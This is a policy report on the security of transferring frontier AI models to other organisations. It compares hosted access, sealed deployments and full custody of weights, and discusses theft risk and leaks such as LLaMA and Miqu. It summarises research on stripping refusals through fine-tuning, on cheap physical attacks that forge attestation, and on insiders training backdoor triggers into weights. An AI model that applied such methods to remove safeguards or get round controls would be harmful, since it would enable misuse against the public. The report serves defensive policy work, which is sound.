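# Security and readiness requirements for transferring frontier AI models to third parties

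## What is transferred, and who takes part

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Most are large language models, which produce text, computer code and, increasingly, sequences of actions on a computer. Few companies can build one, and many organisations want more from those companies than the public product. A foreign defence ministry may want to run the model on its own machines, a testing laboratory may want to examine its internal workings, and a government may want the computers needed to run one. Supplying any of these to another organisation is a transfer. The provider is the developer or state that supplies the model or the computers, and the recipient is the organisation that receives them and is responsible for their use.

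Before delivery, the provider has to judge whether the recipient can protect, operate and account for what it will receive. A structured check of this kind is called a readiness assessment. Governments have long made such checks before delivering weapons, aid or nuclear material. Unlike these goods, a model is a file, and a recipient that can read the file can copy it.

### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

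A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses billions of stored numbers to calculate a probability for each possible next token. These numbers, called weights or parameters, start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps to improve the predictions. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how one large Chinese model was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens, trained further on selected examples, and then trained with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards good answers. The weights hold the results of all this training, so anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model without the training data or the developer's help.

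Developers of closed models, who keep the weights private, do not publish parameter counts, so anyone planning a transfer from the outside has to assume a size. A convenient assumption, called the reference model here, is one trillion parameters at one byte each. That is 10¹² bytes, or about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Two open models from 2026, whose weights anyone can download, suggest that the figure is realistic. Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, and its official version, at one byte per parameter, takes up just over a terabyte, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, but most are stored at four bits, or half a byte, so the file is roughly 1.4 terabytes. Closed frontier models may well be larger, in which case the calculations for the reference model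 scale up in proportion.

Inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, takes a tiny fraction of the equipment that training takes. Arab48's *نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي أوروبي بتريليون معامل يدخل مرحلة الإتاحة المفتوحة* (2026) reported that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia processors. The examples in Mistral's documentation run it on eight, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

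Memory is the main obstacle to running such a model. Large 4 is a "mixture of experts" with 128 specialised sub-networks. Each step of computation uses four of them plus one shared one, so only about 52 billion parameters, or 5% of the total, are active at a time. This saves arithmetic but very little memory, because the next token may need a different four, so the whole model has to stay in memory. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from a company that publishes compressed models, puts the requirement at 1.2 terabytes for the one-byte version. A gaming computer has 16 to 32 gigabytes, plus a dozen or so on its graphics card.

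Compression reduces the hardware needed to run a model. Storing each weight in fewer bits shrinks the file but loses some accuracy. Unsloth offers a version of Large 4 that is 80% smaller and, by the company's own measure, keeps 91% of the original's accuracy. Spider's Web reported that engineers had the model running on a single Apple desktop machine with 512 gigabytes of memory. It produced about 15 tokens a second, which is slow for an agency with hundreds of staff but usable for one person willing to wait. One terabyte is therefore a fair estimate of the file a provider would hand over, but it overstates what someone needs to run a working copy.

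Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's behaviour, at far lower cost than training it from scratch. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical images, or a security agency on its own reports. Fine-tuning needs more equipment than inference because the computer must hold both the weights and the corrections it is computing for them. *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, a guide for the widely used inference program vLLM, lists two Nvidia H200 chips as enough for inference on a smaller Mistral model with 119 billion parameters. Nvidia's *Mistral Small 4* gives a recipe for fine-tuning the model, which the company validated on 32 of the older H100 chips. The minimum may be well below 32, but a recipient whose machines are just big enough for inference may still be unable to fine-tune on them. This limit offers little protection if the recipient can read the weights, because it can copy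 them to larger machines elsewhere.

This matters because of safeguards, the trained refusals, filters and account checks that limit harmful use of a model. The trained refusals are part of the weights. Mistral reports that its own model, Large 4, refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, over prompts from three public test sets, and that a competitor's model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, refuses 51% of the same prompts. Even if these figures are accurate, Large 4 still answers about one in thirty of these requests, and anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the refusals away.

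Filters and account checks are separate software on the provider's servers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which is the model plus an interface, data connections and safety filters. A recipient that receives only the weights has a model and must build the rest of the system itself.

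### Four things a provider can supply

Under hosted access, the recipient sends requests to a model that the provider runs and does not receive the weights. Most customers use frontier models this way. Mistral, for example, charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4. The provider can monitor for misuse to the extent that the contract lets it see the traffic, and it can close the recipient's account.

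In a sealed deployment, the model runs on the recipient's premises, but the provider encrypts the weights so that local staff cannot read them. The weights are decrypted only inside hardware designed to block access even by the machine's administrator. The recipient's data stays on the premises, and the weights stay secret as long as these protections hold.

Full custody means the recipient holds readable weights and can copy or modify them. An open release gives everyone full custody. According to Arab48, Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Reuters that open weights guarantee users continued access even if a developer changes its policies. He conceded that they also make it very hard to restrict who uses the model. Both effects arise because the provider cannot take the model back.

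Finally, a provider can supply computing power without a model, in the form of advanced chips, a whole data centre, or time on machines that somebody else runs. The recipient then trains its own model or downloads an open one. Such a transfer contains nothing secret to steal, but the machines will run any weights their owner can obtain.

A single contract can mix these forms. Microsoft has offered an earlier Mistral model, Large 3, through its own cloud service, with the option to export the weights to the customer's premises. A customer could therefore start with hosted access and later take full custody of the weights under much the same agreement. This hardly matters for an open model, but exporting a closed model's weights would need a separate decision, because the form of transfer determines how much control the provider keeps.

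### The parties

Suppose the cyber-defence agency of an allied state wants to use a model to find weaknesses in its government's networks. A foreign developer agrees to a sealed deployment in a commercial data centre in the agency's country. The agency hires a security firm, whose engineers connect the model to the networks and use it every day. The arrangement now involves six parties.

| Party | In the example | What it answers for |
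|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model, here also the provider | The model's behaviour as delivered, its trained refusals, and corrections when someone finds a flaw |
| Data-centre operator | The firm that owns the building and the machines | Doors, power, repairs, and who can touch the hardware |
| Recipient agency | The cyber-defence agency | Who may use the model and for what, records of use, reports of incidents |
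| Contractor | The security firm | Its own staff, and the software that links the model to the networks |
| State that licenses the export | The developer's government | Whether the transfer may go ahead, and on what conditions |
| State where the machines stand | The agency's own government | The law on the site: police powers, court orders, rules on vetting staff |

Suppose a thief steals an engineer's password and uses the model to plan an attack on a hospital. The contractor has to explain how the password got out. The agency has to notice the odd requests, close the account and tell the developer, which has to find out why the refusals failed. The state that licensed the export may have required prompt notice. The agency cannot shift its responsibility to the contractor, because as the recipient it promised the provider that it would answer for the model's use, no matter who used it.

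The country where the machines are located is easy to overlook because it is usually the recipient's own. If the agency had rented machines in a third country, a court there could order the operator to hand over equipment, and neither the agency nor the developer would have much say.

In practice, providers and recipients divide responsibility in different ways. Arab48 reported that Mistral offers selected partners a specialised version of Large 4, with wider abilities in tasks such as penetration testing (attacking a system, with permission, to find its flaws). Partners are vetted, agree to contractual safeguards, and may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to examine. The public version comes with no warranty, and its licence leaves users to judge whether the model suits their purpose. A provider can therefore assign duties by contract to a named recipient, while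 anyone who downloads the public version takes on nearly all of them alone.

### Why transfers are sought

Allied defence is the motive in the example. States that share networks and intelligence have an interest in each other's security. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) lists defensive tools for cybersecurity and early pandemic detection among the things a leading state might share for its own strategic reasons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) goes much further, proposing that the United States and its allies build frontier models together, with access to advanced chips as a main inducement to join. That proposal is very different from the bilateral deals a licensing office would actually see.

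Public services have a more practical reason. The law may forbid a tax office or a health service to send its records abroad, and neither wants a foreign company's change of policy to halt its work. Developers address these concerns in their marketing. Mistral, for example, promotes Large 4 as a basis for "sovereign AI". In the product launch, it quotes the American contractor Booz Allen, which tested the model on source-code analysis and values being able to adapt it for clients with strict rules on where data may be stored. This testimonial shows what such clients ask for, but it is weak evidence of the model's quality.

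Independent testers want access in order to check the developer's claims. Hurel and colleagues argue that even well-intentioned developers can develop blind spots under commercial pressure. The small field of outside evaluators they describe includes non-profits and firms such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Some tests require only sending queries and reading the answers, while others require a view of the model's internal computations, or the weights themselves. Developers limit access for fear of theft, which leaves evaluators without the information they need for a proper assessment. Google supported the project behind the paper, although this criticism applies to developers as much as to evaluators. Scale is also part of the problem, since a testing firm with a few dozen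 staff may need access as deep as any ministry's but have far less money to secure it.

Other transfers are ordinary commercial sales. Developers want revenue, data-centre operators want customers, and both want to establish themselves in a market before their rivals. An open release can also serve a commercial purpose. For example, news.at reported that Mistral's licence lets companies run and modify Large 4 for their own use, but they must buy a separate licence to sell the model to others as a service.

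The last motive is to share AI's benefits with poorer states, for which Clare and colleagues distinguish three reasons. Some advocates want to speed up growth and improve health care, schooling and farming in countries that would otherwise wait years for the technology. Others want those countries to build their own AI and have a say in its direction. Leading states may see sharing as a way to win partners or to make access conditional on common safety rules. Clare and colleagues also divide what a donor could share into the resources for building AI (computing power, data and training for specialists), access to finished systems, and profits.

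The form of a transfer does not always give recipients what they want. Cheap hosted access may contribute a good deal to growth without making a country more independent, since the provider can still switch it off. Computers and model weights provide more independence, but they are also what a provider has most reason to worry about transferring. Giving money avoids the security problem, but nobody learns to build or run a model from it. Clare and colleagues also raise the more basic objection that the market may spread the benefits without any special effort, given that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. That holds for models that are already open, but a country that wants a capability its developer has decided to keep closed can get it only if the terms of a transfer allow it.

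## Why software that can be copied changes the risk

Terms of transfer are hard to enforce when the recipient can copy what it receives. Governments developed their checks on exported weapons for physical objects, which an inspector can count, and many of those checks fail for a file. Comparing a delivered missile with a delivered set of model weights, assuming the recipient has full custody of each, shows which checks fail.

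### A missile and a file

| Property | Missile | Weights file |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | The supplier sets it, and the recipient cannot easily make more | One at delivery, then as many as the recipient cares to make |
| Serial numbers | Each missile has its own, which an inspector can compare with a list | The provider can hide a mark in each recipient's file, but every further copy has the same mark |
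| Noticing a loss | A theft leaves an empty place in the store | A thief can leave the original exactly where it was |
| Effect of use | Firing destroys the missile | Running the model leaves the file unchanged |
| Spare parts | Batteries and motors age, and the supplier can refuse replacements | The file needs none, and its computers use parts that many sellers stock |
| Taking it back | The recipient can return it, and the supplier can count what comes back | The recipient can delete a copy but cannot prove that it kept no other |

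The ability to copy software probably changes the risk most by making theft harder to notice. If an inspector visits a store that should hold a hundred missiles and finds all of them, with the right serial numbers, she knows that nobody has taken one. Arms suppliers' end-use checks after delivery depend heavily on this kind of counting. But if she finds a model's weights file in place at a data centre, she knows only that the recipient still has it, not whether someone has copied it. Evidence of theft has to come from network logs and access records, which a competent thief will try to alter.

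Use is just as hard to observe. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 US government report on open models, notes that people can run downloaded weights on their own machines, so American developers cannot tell when or how foreign states use them for military research. The report was about open releases, but developers have the same problem with a single recipient that has full custody, unless it agrees to monitoring and the monitoring works.

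An arms supplier keeps some hold over its customer through spare parts, because aircraft and missiles eventually stop working without maintenance. The provider of a hosted model can cut a customer off much faster. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before it supplied its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the company switched the models off for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones. A recipient with the weights on its own servers could have kept using them. The provider's remaining hold over such a recipient is that it can decline to supply the next model.

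### How long a copy takes

The reference model's file is one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second, which many offices and some homes have, takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At ten gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Real connections rarely run at full speed, but even at half speed, a thief using the slower connection could copy the file overnight, in about 4.4 hours.

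A thief who accepts some loss of quality can copy the model faster. A version compressed by 80%, like Unsloth's version of Mistral Large 4, would take about 27 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. Limits on outbound data can stretch these times to weeks or months, but they don't stop an employee from carrying the model out on a drive.

A security team that reviews its alerts each morning would therefore discover the theft after it was over, whereas with most physical goods there is some chance of intercepting them while the thieves are moving them.

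### Why the weakest holder sets the risk

If ten countries hold the same model weights, a thief who succeeds at any one site gets everything he could have taken from all ten. If each country instead held a hundred missiles, a theft from one would put at most a hundred of the thousand at risk.

If each of *n* recipients has an independent yearly chance *p* of having the weights stolen, the chance of no theft in *t* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ. With ten recipients and an assumed *p* of 2%, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, in one year and 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, over three years. The developer also holds the weights. If its own yearly risk is 2% too, delivering to ten recipients raises the total yearly risk from 2% to about 20%.

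Recipients are not equally careful, however. Suppose nine of the ten have a yearly risk of only 0.5% and the tenth has a risk of 10%. The chance of at least one theft is 14%. If the provider halves the risk at all nine careful sites, the total falls to 12%. Halving the risk at the careless site alone lowers it to 9%. These figures understate the problem, because attackers choose their targets and have every reason to look for the easiest site. A high average standard among recipients is therefore poor protection, and a provider needs a minimum that each of them must meet.

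The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Recipients may buy the same servers, run the same software or hire the same contractor, and one flaw could then expose several of them at once. The effect depends on whether the shared flaw replaces part of the 2% risk or adds to it.

| Assumption about the ten recipients | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Independent risks of 2% each | 18% |
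| Same 2% each, but half of it from one shared cause | about 10% |
| Same 2% each, all of it from one shared cause | 2% |
| Independent risks of 2% each, plus a shared flaw with a 5% chance of exposing all ten | 22% |

If all ten sites are breached together or not at all, the average number of thefts stays the same, but the thefts come in clusters and most years have none (second and third rows). Clustering doesn't help a supplier of missiles, who loses the same number in the long run, but it does help a supplier of model weights, because a second theft of the same file adds little to the harm of the first. In practice, though, a shared flaw usually adds risk that nobody had counted, as in the last row. A provider that requires every recipient to use the same security design gains a lot if the design is sound, but exposes all of them at once if it is flawed.

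The 2% is an assumption, and it may be too low for a recipient that interests a foreign intelligence service. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research. It concludes that AI developers face threats from states that no single company can deal with alone. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells the kind of testing the paper recommends, and the paper discloses this. But if the best-funded developers need help against such attackers, a small testing laboratory surely does too.

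### How cheaply safeguards come off

Removing trained refusals by fine-tuning was already cheap for models from 2023. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing. The reference model is about fourteen times larger and needs far more memory. But fine-tuning it may cost less than fourteen times as much if it is a mixture of experts like Mistral Large 4, because that design avoids most of the arithmetic.

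More recent evidence comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). OpenAI researchers further trained gpt-oss, the company's own open model, to comply with unsafe requests, even though it had been through extensive safety training. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The researchers knew the model better than any thief would, so the result is stronger evidence about skilled teams, which a state that stole weights would have, than about amateurs.

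Some developers have tried to train models so that refusals survive later changes. *TamperBench* (2026), which tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open models, cites earlier work on the gap between the claimed and tested strength of these defences. Papers that propose them often report that they withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but when other researchers attacked the best defences, they lasted several hundred steps. Tamper-resistant training may improve, but a provider cannot rely on it today.

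Honest recipients can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users did this while fine-tuning for other purposes, and standard tests often missed the change. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could, without knowing it, make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Hosted fine-tuning, where the customer sends examples and the provider does the training, lets the provider check the result. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared open models with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which was fine-tuned through the company's interface on two general-purpose datasets, for $17.42 and $37.95. The open models became more likely to give harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini became slightly safer on average, although the estimates varied widely, and OpenAI's log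 recorded a safety evaluation of the new model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a team that did remove a closed model's protections through a fine-tuning interface, but the provider of a hosted model can find the altered version and delete it.

Some models have few safeguards to remove. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open models on cyberattack tasks for its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and their safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got past those refusals without altering the model. A provider considering full custody should therefore judge a model by what it can do without refusals, because a thief could use it that way.

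### Two leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed to use them only for non-commercial research. About a week later somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and within days hobbyists were running compressed versions on laptops. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but this did little to stop the spread. The source of the leak presumably had approved access, but nobody has publicly established who it was.

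Meta had checked whether applicants were real researchers with a plausible purpose. This was a reasonable test of intentions, but it didn't assess whether a university department could keep a file secret, or whether each of its members wanted to. The number of recipients increased the risk further. If each holder had the 2% annual chance of theft assumed above, a hundred holders would have an 87% chance of at least one theft in a year.

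In late January 2024, a model called "Miqu" appeared online, and users noticed that it behaved much like Mistral's own models. Dataconomy (2024) reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on 31 January that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an older model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. Even compressed, it matched or beat Mistral's best open model on most tasks in early user tests, according to The Decoder.

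The customer may have intended to keep its promise, but one employee broke it, apparently out of enthusiasm. Background checks for criminals and spies are not designed to find that. According to Mensch's statement, quoted by VentureBeat, the copy contained a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify which customer received it. Watermarking probably helps to deter recipients who expect the provider to trace a leak, but it could not get the file back.

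Neither model was dangerous by today's standards, and neither company seems to have guarded its file as closely as it would guard a frontier model now. Mensch said that Mistral had distributed its model "quite openly". The two cases don't show how often transfers lead to leaks, because companies do not publish how many private transfers went well. Both leaks became known only because the leakers published the files. A spy would have kept the copy secret, so the known cases are a poor guide to the number of thefts.

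### How far the argument holds

Using stolen weights still takes scarce computers and people who know how to run them, but a thief can skip training, for which the shortage of chips is severe. In July 2026, the Transformer newsletter issue *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported that the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model, and that Huawei could give him 16,000. Running a stolen model like Large 4 may take only eight processors. Stolen weights are therefore worth most to an organisation that lacks the chips to train its own model, and NTIA warned that available weights could let states get around American chip controls in this way.

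Running costs are modest too. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A thief would need far more hardware to run thousands of attempts at once, so the scarcity of hardware limits the scale of misuse.

Using a stolen model also takes skill. Woodward and Rogoyski discuss the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-sponsored group used an AI system to carry out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. The group's tools were unsophisticated, but its operators still had to check the output by hand because the model sometimes invented results. The need for computers and trained staff is therefore a real obstacle for a lone amateur but a much smaller one for an intelligence service,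 which already has both and is also the likeliest thief of well-guarded weights.

A better reply is that secrecy delays open models by only a few months. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes a May 2026 estimate that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The October 2025 estimate was about three months. The lag is longer in cyber capabilities. Epoch estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two institutes used different tests, and the newest open model had changed between their estimates, so these figures do not show that the lag is growing again.

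A lag of months can also mean a large difference in ability. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step network attack. NIST reported that the model reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Results vary by test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, in its developer's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known security flaws but trailed both at exploiting them. The lag could widen if China restricts its open releases. According to the trade site Forkast, China's commerce ministry has been consulting companies about limiting foreign access to weights.

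If the lag stays near six months, a model file matters for only about half a year, and the combined risk of theft across ten recipients is about 10%, well below the 45% for three years. This is a serious argument for sharing a model whose open equivalent is close to release. It helps much less with a continuing arrangement, because a recipient will want each new model as it appears. Ten sites then always hold a current file, and the chance that a thief takes a current one at some point in three years is again 45%. Even a few months can matter a great deal. A theft on the day of delivery would take away what AISI describes as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools without the safeguards.

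Finally, states already license the transfer of military technology that a recipient can copy, such as technical drawings, source code and cyber tools. They manage the risk by vetting people, forbidding onward transfer and holding some things back. The United States refused to give even close allies the full source code of the F-35 fighter. A provider of weights can borrow from these rules, but stolen weights are easier to use than many stolen designs. A drawing of a jet engine is of little use without a factory, materials and years of practice, whereas weights work as soon as somebody loads them onto suitable machines. Cyber tools are more like weights in this respect. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a hacking tool widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, and within weeks other attackers had used it in WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British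 hospitals. That tool depended on one flaw in Windows, which Microsoft had already fixed for those who installed the update, but no single update would protect against a model that can find new flaws.

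## Choosing between hosted access, a sealed deployment and full custody

The surest way to keep a recipient from losing the weights is never to give it a readable copy. Under hosted access, the weights stay in the provider's data centre, and in a sealed deployment they leave it only in encrypted form. Both options have drawbacks for the recipient. A hosted customer depends on the provider every day, while a sealed deployment needs special hardware, a guarded building and a provider that keeps supplying the key.

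| | Hosted access | Sealed deployment | Full custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient can do | Send requests, and fine-tune if the provider offers it | Run the model on its own premises and keep its data there | Run, copy, inspect and modify the model without asking anyone |
| What the provider can see | Accounts, volume of use and, if the contract allows, the requests | Which machines request a key and what software they run, but usually not the requests | Only what the recipient reports |
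| What the provider can revoke | All access, within minutes | The key, at the next restart or renewal | Nothing it has delivered |
| Main attacks | Stolen passwords, tricks that get past refusals, imitation of the model from its answers | Stolen passwords, tricks, imitation, physical attacks on the machines | Theft of the file by hackers or staff, removal of safeguards, hidden changes to the weights |
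| What the recipient must have | Control of accounts, records of use, a fallback if access ends | Control of accounts, approved hardware, a guarded building, updates agreed with the provider | Protection against skilled thieves, its own filters and monitoring, staff who can test the model |

### Hosted access

Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the user sees only the model's output. Grey-box access adds such things as token probabilities and the option to fine-tune the model on the user's own examples. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the training data. A provider can offer black-box and grey-box access from its own servers, so a recipient that wants to adapt a model does not necessarily need a copy of it.

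A hosted model can still be imitated through distillation, which means training another model on a large number of its answers. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2025 statement by OpenAI that DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models using mass automated queries. The alleged abuse involved no break-in, since the interface was open to any customer. At Mistral's price for Large 4, a billion tokens of output cost $2,100. That is too little to deter imitators, so the provider has to detect distillation from the pattern of requests.

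Stolen login details are a more ordinary danger. In August 2025 Google's threat-intelligence team reported that attackers had stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records, and used them to take large volumes of data. In the cyber-defence agency example, the contractor's software would hold the same kind of token. The agency needs to know who holds each token, and the tokens should expire automatically. This is routine security work, which is why hosted access suits recipients that could never protect a weights file.

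Hosted access also carries risks for the recipient. Woodward and Rogoyski borrow two terms from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A state at the hub of a network can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). A ministry that sends its questions to a foreign company's servers is exposed to both. Technology can reduce the risk of surveillance. Gekker and colleagues describe hosted services in which the customer can verify that its data enters only protected memory, where even the cloud company's administrators cannot read it. However, a provider that cannot read requests has a harder time spotting misuse, and no technology stops a provider from closing an account.

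### How a sealed deployment works

Computers routinely encrypt files on disk and messages in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and an administrator can then read it from memory. Confidential computing prevents this with a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the processor and its memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. Gekker and colleagues note that this lets the provider of a closed model run it on hardware that somebody else owns.

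1. The provider encrypts the weights, sends the file to the recipient, and keeps the key on its own server. Anyone who copies the file on the way gets nothing usable.
2. The recipient's machine starts up, and its processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. The processor puts the fingerprint in a report and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed proof is remote attestation.
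3. The provider's key server checks the report. The signature must come from a genuine chip of an approved type, and the fingerprint must match software that the provider has approved. The report must also contain a random number that the server sent moments earlier, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
4. If everything matches, the server releases the key, encrypted so that only the protected area on that machine can open it.
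5. The machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and runs the model there. Staff can send requests and read answers, but they cannot read the weights.

In the strictest version, the machine loses the key whenever it restarts and has to pass the check again. The provider can then withdraw the model by refusing the next request, but a power cut while the cable is broken would also stop the recipient's work. A looser version lets the machine keep the key for a fixed period. Suppose the period is 30 days and the machine renews the key every night. If a storm breaks the cable, the recipient can keep using the model for about a month, but it could also unplug the cable and delay a withdrawal by the same amount. A longer period protects the recipient from longer outages but can make the provider wait longer to withdraw the model, so they should agree on the period before delivery.

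The provider and recipient also need to agree on how to handle updates, including a procedure for urgent patches. Every security patch changes the software's fingerprint, and the key server will refuse a machine patched before the provider has approved the change. The recipient should inspect the software before approving it, because it is letting a foreign company run code on its premises that its own administrators cannot monitor.

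Gekker and colleagues report a substantial gap between demonstrations of confidential computing for AI and production systems. Chip makers have no common format for attestation, so a machine with an AMD processor and Nvidia accelerators (the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic) needs separate checks for each. Organisations also lack tools for monitoring a system without breaching its protected area, and they are unsure how to investigate an incident when they cannot look inside. In a transfer, the provider's filters therefore have to run inside the protected area, and the recipient has to do most of the monitoring for misuse.

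### What the hardware does not yet protect against

Confidential computing works best against remote hackers and curious administrators. It is weaker against someone who can open the machine, as the recipient of a sealed deployment can.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what it would take to stop attacks by the most capable states. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that worked with security staff from frontier developers. SL5 is the highest of five security levels for model weights defined by RAND, an American research institute. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

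Current accelerators fall short of this level. Thiergart and colleagues write that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected environment on the machine's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. An attacker who defeats that environment also undermines the accelerator's protection. Commercial threat models, in which manufacturers define the attacks their products should resist, exclude physical attacks.

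The exclusion matters because physical attacks have become cheap. Academic researchers published two in autumn 2025. Battering RAM reported equipment costs of about $50, and TEE.fail reported under $1,000. TEE.fail also obtained keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key could make an unprotected machine pass the provider's check, and the key server would then release the key to the weights. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks. The reported costs cover only equipment, and the attacks also took skill and access to the server, but a state with a sealed deployment would have both.

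Thiergart and colleagues also warn about attacks that extract data by combining individually permitted operations. They want accelerators that control their own memory, encrypt the links between chips and resist tampering. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the need to trust the main processor. Such features take years to develop, so anyone who wants them has to press manufacturers while a chip is still being designed.

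For now, a sealed deployment probably protects the weights well against the recipient's staff but poorly against its government. A provider should agree to one in a technically capable state only if it would accept that state's government reading the weights. Guards, locks and vetted staff are still needed to keep everyone else away from the hardware.

### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues propose a more radical solution, the secure weight module. This sealed device would store the weights and do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant case. Banks and certificate authorities already keep cryptographic keys in similar devices, called hardware security modules. Those contain fairly simple chips, whereas a weight module would need something close to a full AI accelerator.

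Much of the security gain would come from a simpler design. A protected environment on an ordinary server relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The proposed module has no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy data. It would hold the weights in write-once storage, keep the user's inputs in separate memory, and run an independent monitor that raises an alarm at any invalid operation. Engineers might also be able to prove mathematically that parts of such a simple design are secure, which is hardly practical for a commercial chip with billions of transistors.

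Sealed modules are not yet available to buy. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against state-level attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the complete module to be several years away from production. They suggest keeping the loss of speed below about 10%. Even a perfectly sealed module would not prevent distillation, because a user could still collect the model's answers. That problem may be worse in a sealed deployment than under hosted access, because the provider usually can't see the queries.

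The module could also change whom the parties have to trust. In today's systems, the chip manufacturer, often a company in a third country, manages the keys by default. If the provider and recipient shared control of the module's keys, they could depend less on that company, but they would have to agree in advance on who may replace the keys and under what circumstances.

### Full custody

A recipient with readable weights can run the model on any suitable machine, with no connection to the provider, for as long as it likes. It can also study the model's internal computations and fine-tune the model on secret material. However, the recipient takes over work the provider does for hosted customers. It needs its own filters and account checks, people who can test the model after each change, and a way to install corrected versions when someone finds a flaw.

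Custody also lets insiders alter the weights, say by training in a hidden response to a secret phrase, which changes the model for every later user. Hurel and colleagues contrast this with a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training, but only until the session ends. A recipient therefore needs to restrict who can change the weights and regularly compare the working copy with a fingerprint of the approved one.

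Model weights are of little use without the hardware to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more accelerators for Kimi K3. They estimate that a state starting with little would need to spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars on domestic hardware to serve its government and critical infrastructure. A ministry that asks for custody without such a budget probably has not planned how it would use the weights.

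### RUSI's ratings, and how far they apply to states

The framework by Hurel and colleagues, published in May 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, is the most systematic attempt so far to compare kinds of access. It draws on three workshops and individual consultations, involving 39 experts in total. It sets out seven categories of risk and treats "weaponisation" as a possible outcome of them. Its summary names six types of access, which the full matrix divides into eight rows. Four of those rows matter most for transfers.

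| Risk | Sending queries | Reading the model's internals | Changing the internals | Access to the computing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft, including distillation | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Low | Medium | – | Low |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High | Medium |
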